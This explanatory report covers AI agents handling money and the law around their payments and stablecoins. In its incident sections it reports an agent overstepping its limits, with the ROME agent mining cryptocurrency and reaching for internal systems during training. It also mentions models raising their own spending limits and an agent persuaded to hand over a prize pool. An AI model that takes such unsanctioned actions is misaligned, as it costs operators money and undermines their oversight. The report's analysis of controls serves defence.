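Freysa is a clearer example of persuasion. In November 2024, a user talked this agent into handing over a $47,000 prize pool, according to a news report that Marino and Juels cite. The agent was part of a game in which people paid to try to persuade it, so its operators expected someone to succeed eventually. The incident is good evidence that persuasion alone could get an agent to give up its money in 2024, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens when operators are trying to prevent it.

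### Mining that nobody asked for

ROME, the agent in the Alibaba case, had no wallet. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, describes the incident, which occurred while researchers were training the agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success. The tasks mostly involved writing and running code in a closed environment.

The company's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with records of the agent's activity.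 The alerts consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

None of the agent's tasks had called for mining or outside connections. The mining took computing power away from training and raised the company's costs, though the paper gives no figure. In a large training run, an agent that diverted 100 rented chips at $2 an hour each would cost its operator $4,800 a day, and the coins it mined might well be worth much less.

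The matching times are strong evidence that the agent's own actions caused the traffic, but weaker evidence about why it acted. The paper calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, which fits the theory that money and computing power help with almost any goal. But it does not show that the agent had a plan for the coins, or even that it would have kept them. A model trained on a lot of text about running servers could also have tried mining as one of many things people do with a powerful computer, without aiming to get money.

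Whatever the reason, a spending limit would not have helped, because the agent was earning money, not spending it. An agent that can run code can create a new wallet without asking anyone, and that wallet has no limit unless the agent sets one. The operator therefore has to control what the agent's machine can connect to and watch how much computing power it uses. At Alibaba, the warning came from the firewall, not from the measurements the researchers used to follow training. Someone also read the alerts and acted on them, whereas nobody acted on the 97 emails at Knight Capital.

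The researchers responded by building training examples around such temptations. In one, an agent editing code could finish sooner by changing protected system files, and the sample answer shows it completing the task without changing them. Such training may make the behaviour rarer, but it depends on the researchers anticipating the right temptations, and they had not anticipated mining.

### The AI tool inside Binance

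On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, more than 80 times what AI agents spent in a year by Keyrock's count. The FBI holds North Korea responsible. In its initial report, Binance (2026) says the thieves used several methods over a months-long campaign, including a compromised internal AI tool, fake job interviews and malicious software.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues that the only new element in the theft was the AI tool on the victim's side, rather than any AI the thieves brought. Segal considers every other step conventional and says none of them needed an AI model. Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so it benefits from interest in fake interviews, but Segal's judgement agrees with Binance's own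 list of methods.

The tool helped the thieves get further into the company, but they made the transfers through other systems and might have found another way in without it. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole $6.34 billion loss to an AI agent. The case is still relevant because the tool could be dangerous without having a wallet. A company that limits only the agents it has authorised to pay could overlook an AI assistant with access to the computers of people who look after its wallets.

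The theft lasted almost four hours, with the first unauthorised transfers at 20:05 UTC and the last at 23:56. Binance suspended withdrawals during that time, but this stopped only its normal withdrawal system. Permissions that the thieves had already recorded on a blockchain remained valid until the company cancelled them separately. A kill switch for an AI agent could have the same gap, because switching off the agent prevents new instructions but does not stop withdrawals by a smart contract that the agent has already authorised to take money.

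Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about 45% of the stolen assets. The company promised to cover the rest of the loss, and by October 31 it had replaced 98% of the affected tokens. Its customers were fortunate that the victim was the world's largest exchange. Binance has since rebuilt the affected systems, tightened control of employees' devices and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. The new detection software will be safer if it can raise alarms but cannot change the systems it monitors.

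### Limits on the provider's servers

Wallet providers have added controls over the same period, though not necessarily in response to these incidents. Coinbase for Agents, which started in June 2026, lets customers connect an AI agent to their existing Coinbase account. Coinbase said the product had built-in limits from the first day, and customers could confine the agent to a separate portfolio and hide their other holdings from it. But an agent could also draw on the main balance, and the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant reported that controls over maximum trade size, total spending and permitted services would come later.

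On November 2 Coinbase began letting AI agents trade perpetual futures for eligible customers outside the United States, according to The Defiant's *Coinbase Opens Deribit-Powered Perpetuals to AI Agents* (2026). Nine days later it added controls that PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) describes as giving customers more authority over how their agents trade. Bulusu's *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* (2026) reports that customers can set trading limits and choose which products an agent may use, and that Coinbase enforces both on its own servers.

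The limits are on Coinbase's servers, so an agent could raise them only by getting into the customer's settings. This protection is useful because nine of the ten models that Breckenridge and colleagues tested raised their own limit at least once.

Perpetual futures make it harder to choose a sensible limit, because a position can be much larger than the money behind it. A $1,000 limit on the position caps the agent's exposure at $1,000, while the same limit on the money put up would allow $10,000 of exposure at ten times leverage. Customers need to know whether their limit applies to the position or to the money put up.

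Whether a customer must approve an agent's orders depends on the software they connect. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* reports that Coinbase's plugin for ChatGPT requires the customer to approve every order, while a separate connection lets agents trade without approval. Someone who gets tired of approving $20 purchases can switch to that connection. Customers who keep using the plugin may begin to approve orders without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings. A limit on the server still applies in that case.

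Circle goes further in protecting operators who don't set limits. An agent can spend at most 100 USDC a month on any blockchain for which its operator has set no limit. To change this limit, an operator must set caps per transaction, day, week and month together. With caps of $20, $50, $150 and $400, a thief who controlled the agent unnoticed could take $50 in a day or $150 in a week, losses that few people would write about publicly.

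Circle also counts token approvals, which let another party take tokens later, toward an agent's spending limit. The full amount counts as soon as the agent grants the approval. An agent that approves 80 USDC has used 80 USDC of its limit, even if the other party takes only 5. This rule prevents an agent from granting approvals worth more than it may spend. An operator who shuts down an agent should still cancel its approvals, because they can remain valid after the shutdown.

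## Who must pay, and what current rules require

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to buy a used camera for up to $200, and the agent pays $2,000 to a fraudster who never sends the camera. The fraudster owes the money back but has usually disappeared. Whether the customer or a bank bears the loss depends heavily on how the agent paid and in which country.

### A $2,000 payment from a $200 budget

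In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, cover consumers' debit cards and most electronic transfers from their bank accounts. The bank must refund unauthorised payments, but a customer whose card is stolen can lose up to $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, and generally up to $500 if they report it later.

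| Payment method | Who probably bears the loss | Best chance of getting the money back |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | The customer if the payment counts as authorised, otherwise mostly the bank | A chargeback, because the camera never arrived |
| Bank transfer | The same, except that the customer nearly always bears the loss on a wire | The recipient's bank still has the money and agrees to return it |
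| Stablecoin | The customer | The issuer freezes the coins before the fraudster exchanges them |

The debit card is the safest of the three for this customer. Card network rules allow a chargeback for goods that never arrived, even if the customer authorised the payment, while bank transfers have no equivalent.

Wires generally fall under state commercial law instead of Regulation E. The bank can refuse to refund an unauthorized wire if it followed a reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. An agent that logs in with the customer's password and codes will pass that procedure.

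Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Fenwick, point out in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that Regulation E's protections have not covered payments made entirely in cryptocurrency. The customer would lose the full $2,000 unless the wallet provider had breached its contract. If the provider's servers failed to enforce a $200 limit the customer had set, for example, the customer could sue, though the provider's terms may cap what it owes.

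### Whether the customer authorised the payment

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The rule makes an exception for anyone the customer gave the card or password to. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If an agent counts as such a person, the customer loses all $2,000, including the $1,800 they never agreed to spend.

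An agent is not a person, however, so a court would have to decide who initiated the payment:

- **The customer,** using the agent as a tool. The payment is authorised, as it would be if the customer had typed the wrong amount.
- **The company that runs the agent.** The customer gave it the means to pay, so the exception applies and the bank owes nothing. The customer might still have a claim against the company.
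- **The fraudster,** by controlling the agent. The payment is unauthorised and the bank must refund it.

The third reading is most convincing when the fraudster used prompt injection. A thief who hijacks a customer's computer and sends a transfer has made an unauthorised payment, and hidden text that takes over an agent does much the same thing. The reading is least convincing when the fraudster only advertised a camera that did not exist and the agent believed the advertisement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation E, treats a payment as authorised when the customer was deceived into sending it themselves. A refund could therefore depend on how the fraudster fooled the agent, which the bank cannot see.

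Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account authorises the payments it makes, and what happens when the agent disobeys its instructions. In a dispute, however, the bank has to prove that the payment was authorised, and it cannot increase the customer's share of the loss from an unauthorised payment on the grounds that the customer was careless.

A signed record of the customer's instructions, such as an AP2 mandate, could help either side. It would prove that the customer allowed only $200, but also that they chose to let software pay for them. No court or regulator has yet tested such a record.

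### Refunds in the UK and the EU

In the UK, the customer would have a better chance of getting the money back after a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers who are tricked by fraudsters into sending money to another UK account, up to £85,000 per claim. A bank may deduct up to £100, and can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. After a £2,000 fraud, the customer would normally receive at least £1,900. The sending and receiving banks would each pay half of the reimbursement.

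This scheme covers payments that the customer authorised, so it avoids the argument that American courts face. It also gives the receiving bank a reason to close fraudsters' accounts. But it was designed for fraudsters who deceive a consumer, and a bank might argue that the fraudster in this case deceived only a piece of software. The scheme does not cover card or cryptocurrency payments, or a payment of £2,000 that an agent sends to an honest person by mistake.

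Under EU law, the code that approves an online payment must generally be tied to a specific amount and payee, so an approval for €200 should not work for €2,000. A bank that fails to make the required check must normally refund the customer. Small payments can be exempt, and merchants can charge a card later under permission the customer gave earlier, which is a convenient way for agents to pay.

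Even then, the customer has eight weeks to reclaim a payment made through the merchant if they never approved an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. A charge ten times the budget looks like a strong case for a refund. The UK kept this right after leaving the EU.

None of these rules mentions AI agents. In January 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of AI's long-term effects on consumer finance, including the effects of more autonomous, agentic systems.

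### Contracts made by software

The customer cannot recover anything from the agent. AI has no legal personhood in the United States, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). It cannot own property or owe a debt, so a court must hold a user, developer, platform or some other legal person responsible. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

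US law had rules for contracts made by software long before AI models could make purchases. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew the terms. The official commentary treats the program as a tool and holds its user responsible for the result. A 2000 federal law also upholds these contracts, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

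If the $2,000 had gone to an honest shop for a real camera, the operator would probably have to honour the purchase, because the shop could not have known about the $200 limit. The shop would have a weaker claim if it had received a mandate that stated the limit. The victim can cancel a contract with a fraudster, but cancelling does not bring the money back.

The 1999 law also lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct it. This would protect a person who meant to order one camera from an AI-run shop but ordered ten. The rule does not cover an operator whose own agent makes the mistake.

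The commentary to the 1999 law anticipated programs that could act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the law to them. A Singapore case shows why this may be difficult. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led a trading program owned by B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer had known and intended when writing the software. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the developers of an AI model do not have any particular trade in mind, and the operator may have given it only a general goal.

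Even a clear rule that the operator must pay helps little if the operator is a company with no money, as in Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

### When a wallet provider is a money transmitter

A US business that accepts money from one person and passes it to another is a money transmitter. It must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and usually needs a licence in every state where it operates. Whether a company that provides an agent's wallet is a transmitter depends mainly on who controls the money. FinCEN guidance from 2019 treats a company that holds and controls customers' cryptocurrency as a transmitter, but not one that only supplies software for customers who keep their own keys. It also exempts a provider that holds one of two required keys and so cannot pay anyone on its own.

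Klungness and colleagues are more cautious about providers that share control. They think a platform may need a licence if it co-holds keys, can override or pause payments, or pools users' money, even if it calls its product a shopping assistant. A tool that only carries out payments the user has already approved, and cannot redirect or delay them, is much less likely to need one.

A wallet that refuses the $2,000 payment protects the customer, but the power to refuse payments is also evidence of control. A provider that wanted to avoid licensing might therefore leave the limit to the agent's own software, where the agent could change it. Regulators could remove this incentive by stating that a provider does not become a money transmitter just by blocking payments above the customer's own limit.

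### What a stablecoin issuer must do

Issuers of dollar stablecoins face more detailed rules. The US GENIUS Act became law on July 18, 2025. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) calls a coin tied to a single official currency an e-money token.

| | GENIUS Act | MiCA, for e-money tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue | An approved subsidiary of an insured bank, or an issuer approved by federal or state regulators | An authorised bank or electronic money institution |
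| Reserve | At least a dollar per coin in cash, bank deposits, Treasury securities with 93 days or less to run, overnight loans secured by Treasuries, or funds that hold these | At least 30% in bank deposits (60% for the largest coins), and the rest in safe, liquid assets in the same currency |
| Redemption | Prompt, under a published policy with disclosed fees | At par, at any time, for any holder, normally without a fee |
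| Disclosure | A monthly reserve report, which an accounting firm examines and the chief executive certifies | A public document on the issuer, the coin and its risks |
| Interest to holders | Banned | Banned |
| Freezing | The issuer must be able to freeze coins and must obey lawful orders to do so | No general duty, though EU sanctions law still applies |
| In force | From January 18, 2027 | Since June 30, 2024 |

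MiCA gives every holder a right to redeem, whereas USDC and USDT holders have mostly depended on approved traders. MiCA also limits the use of foreign-currency coins for everyday payments in the EU. An issuer must stop creating a dollar coin once such payments average more than a million a day and their total value averages more than €200 million a day. Agents could easily pass the first threshold, but a million payments at the 14-cent average that Visa and Artemis found would total only $140,000.

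The US rules for stablecoins under the GENIUS Act are unfinished. Congress wanted many of them by July 18, 2026, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule on October 21. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the rule covers reserves, redemption, risk management and audits, and will take effect with the Act in January. The OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule.

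The Federal Reserve asked for comments on its proposed stablecoin rules only in late September, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*. On December 1, its head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that finishing the rules by January 18 would be "difficult". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) expected to publish its main rule before the end of the year, according to Basis Desk's *FDIC's Hill Urges Congress to Fix GENIUS Act Resolution Rules* (2026).

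Circle already freezes coins, and the duty to freeze makes this compulsory. It might help the victim of the $2,000 fraud, but only if a court or agency issued an order before the fraudster swapped the coins for ether. A freeze would also be more useful if investigators knew who owned the address. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that a June proposal would require issuers to identify only customers they deal with directly, because the agencies thought it unfeasible to check every holder. Circle would therefore not know the identity of a fraudster who receives USDC from an agent.

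### Whether an agent could issue a dollar coin

An AI agent cannot lawfully be the issuer of a dollar stablecoin in the United States once the GENIUS Act takes effect. A&O Shearman's *OCC issues proposed rules to implement the GENIUS Act* explains that it will be unlawful for anyone but a permitted issuer to issue one, and all permitted issuers are approved companies. Anyone who knowingly takes part in unlawful issuance risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation and five years in prison. This penalty is aimed at the people behind an agent, and would have no effect on an agent that nobody could trace to an owner.

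The federal ban does not apply until January 18. State licensing laws and fraud laws already apply, so an operator whose agent sold coins with a false promise of redemption could be liable now.

An approved issuer may let an agent run its minting software but remains responsible for every coin. A start-up could not easily become an approved issuer to do this. The OCC proposed in February that new issuers have at least $5 million of capital, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *OCC issues proposed rule on stablecoin regulation* (2026).

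The law can make an agent's token hard to sell, though it cannot prevent the agent from publishing the token contract. From July 2028, exchanges and similar firms may not offer Americans a payment stablecoin from an issuer that lacks approval or does not meet the conditions for foreign issuers. Sanneh's *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* covers the rules on exchanges' liability that the Treasury proposed in August 2026.

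The Act's definition of a payment stablecoin also leaves a gap, because it covers only coins that the issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. TerraUSD's holders could redeem their coins only for LUNA, so a similar coin would probably fall outside the definition. The Act orders the Treasury to study coins of this kind but does not ban them. An agent could also mint a token without promising holders anything, as many people already do. MiCA is stricter, because it requires authorisation for any coin presented as having a stable value against an official currency, whatever method is used to keep it stable.

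### Free banking or national banking

In a statement carried by Newsroom America's *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the GENIUS Act to the 1863 law that created national bank notes. Harris and Rogoff (2026), in *Stablecoins and the Dollar*, instead find the new regime closer to the chaotic free banking that came before 1863, and add that illicit finance and corruption could undermine trust in stablecoins.

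The reserve rules support Bessent's comparison. Free banks failed when their long-term state bonds lost much of their value, whereas GENIUS issuers may hold only cash and very short-term claims. If interest rates rose by one percentage point, a 93-day Treasury bill would lose about 0.25% of its value, or $250,000 on a reserve of $100 million. An issuer with $5 million of capital could easily absorb that loss. OCC head Jonathan Gould describes the rule's standards for reserves and redemption as strong.

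Carlson gives two more arguments for this side. National banks got into trouble in panics because of their deposits and loans, and GENIUS issuers will not have those other liabilities. The banks' notes held their value, which suggests that private money can survive a crisis if its backing is beyond doubt and holders can redeem it promptly even after the issuer fails.

The rules on redemption and guarantees fit Harris and Rogoff's comparison better. Unlike national bank notes, stablecoins issued under the GENIUS Act have no government guarantee. Each issuer redeems only its own coins, and states may supervise issuers with up to $10 billion in coins outstanding. Carlson also notes that reserves may include bank deposits above the insured limit. Circle's $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank was such a deposit, so the reserve rules alone would not prevent a repeat of the March 2023 weekend.

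### When an issuer fails

In February 2026, Carlson wrote that the rules for redeeming a failed issuer's coins had not yet been developed. The Act gives coin holders the first claim on the reserve, as Canada gave noteholders a first claim on bank assets in 1880. If an issuer goes bankrupt, the court must try to order payments to begin within 14 days of a hearing on the matter. MiCA goes further by requiring issuers to prepare a plan for redeeming their coins in an orderly way if they fail.

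The American procedure is still incomplete. On December 1, the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, told Congress that the Act does not make clear how to wind up an uninsured national bank that issues stablecoins. According to Basis Desk, Hill fears that the FDIC could have to do this without a clear source of money. Only insured banks pay into the deposit insurance fund, and Hill argued that it must not pay for the failure of uninsured ones. The FDIC is considering a rule, but Hill asked Congress to amend the Act because someone could challenge such a rule in court.

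This gap could affect well-known issuers. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved national trust bank charters for several cryptocurrency firms, including Circle and Paxos. Such banks usually have no deposit insurance. If one failed with coins outstanding, holders would have a first claim on safe assets but would not know who would pay them or when. Those who could not wait might have to sell at a discount, as some holders of the Consolidated Bank's notes did in 1879.
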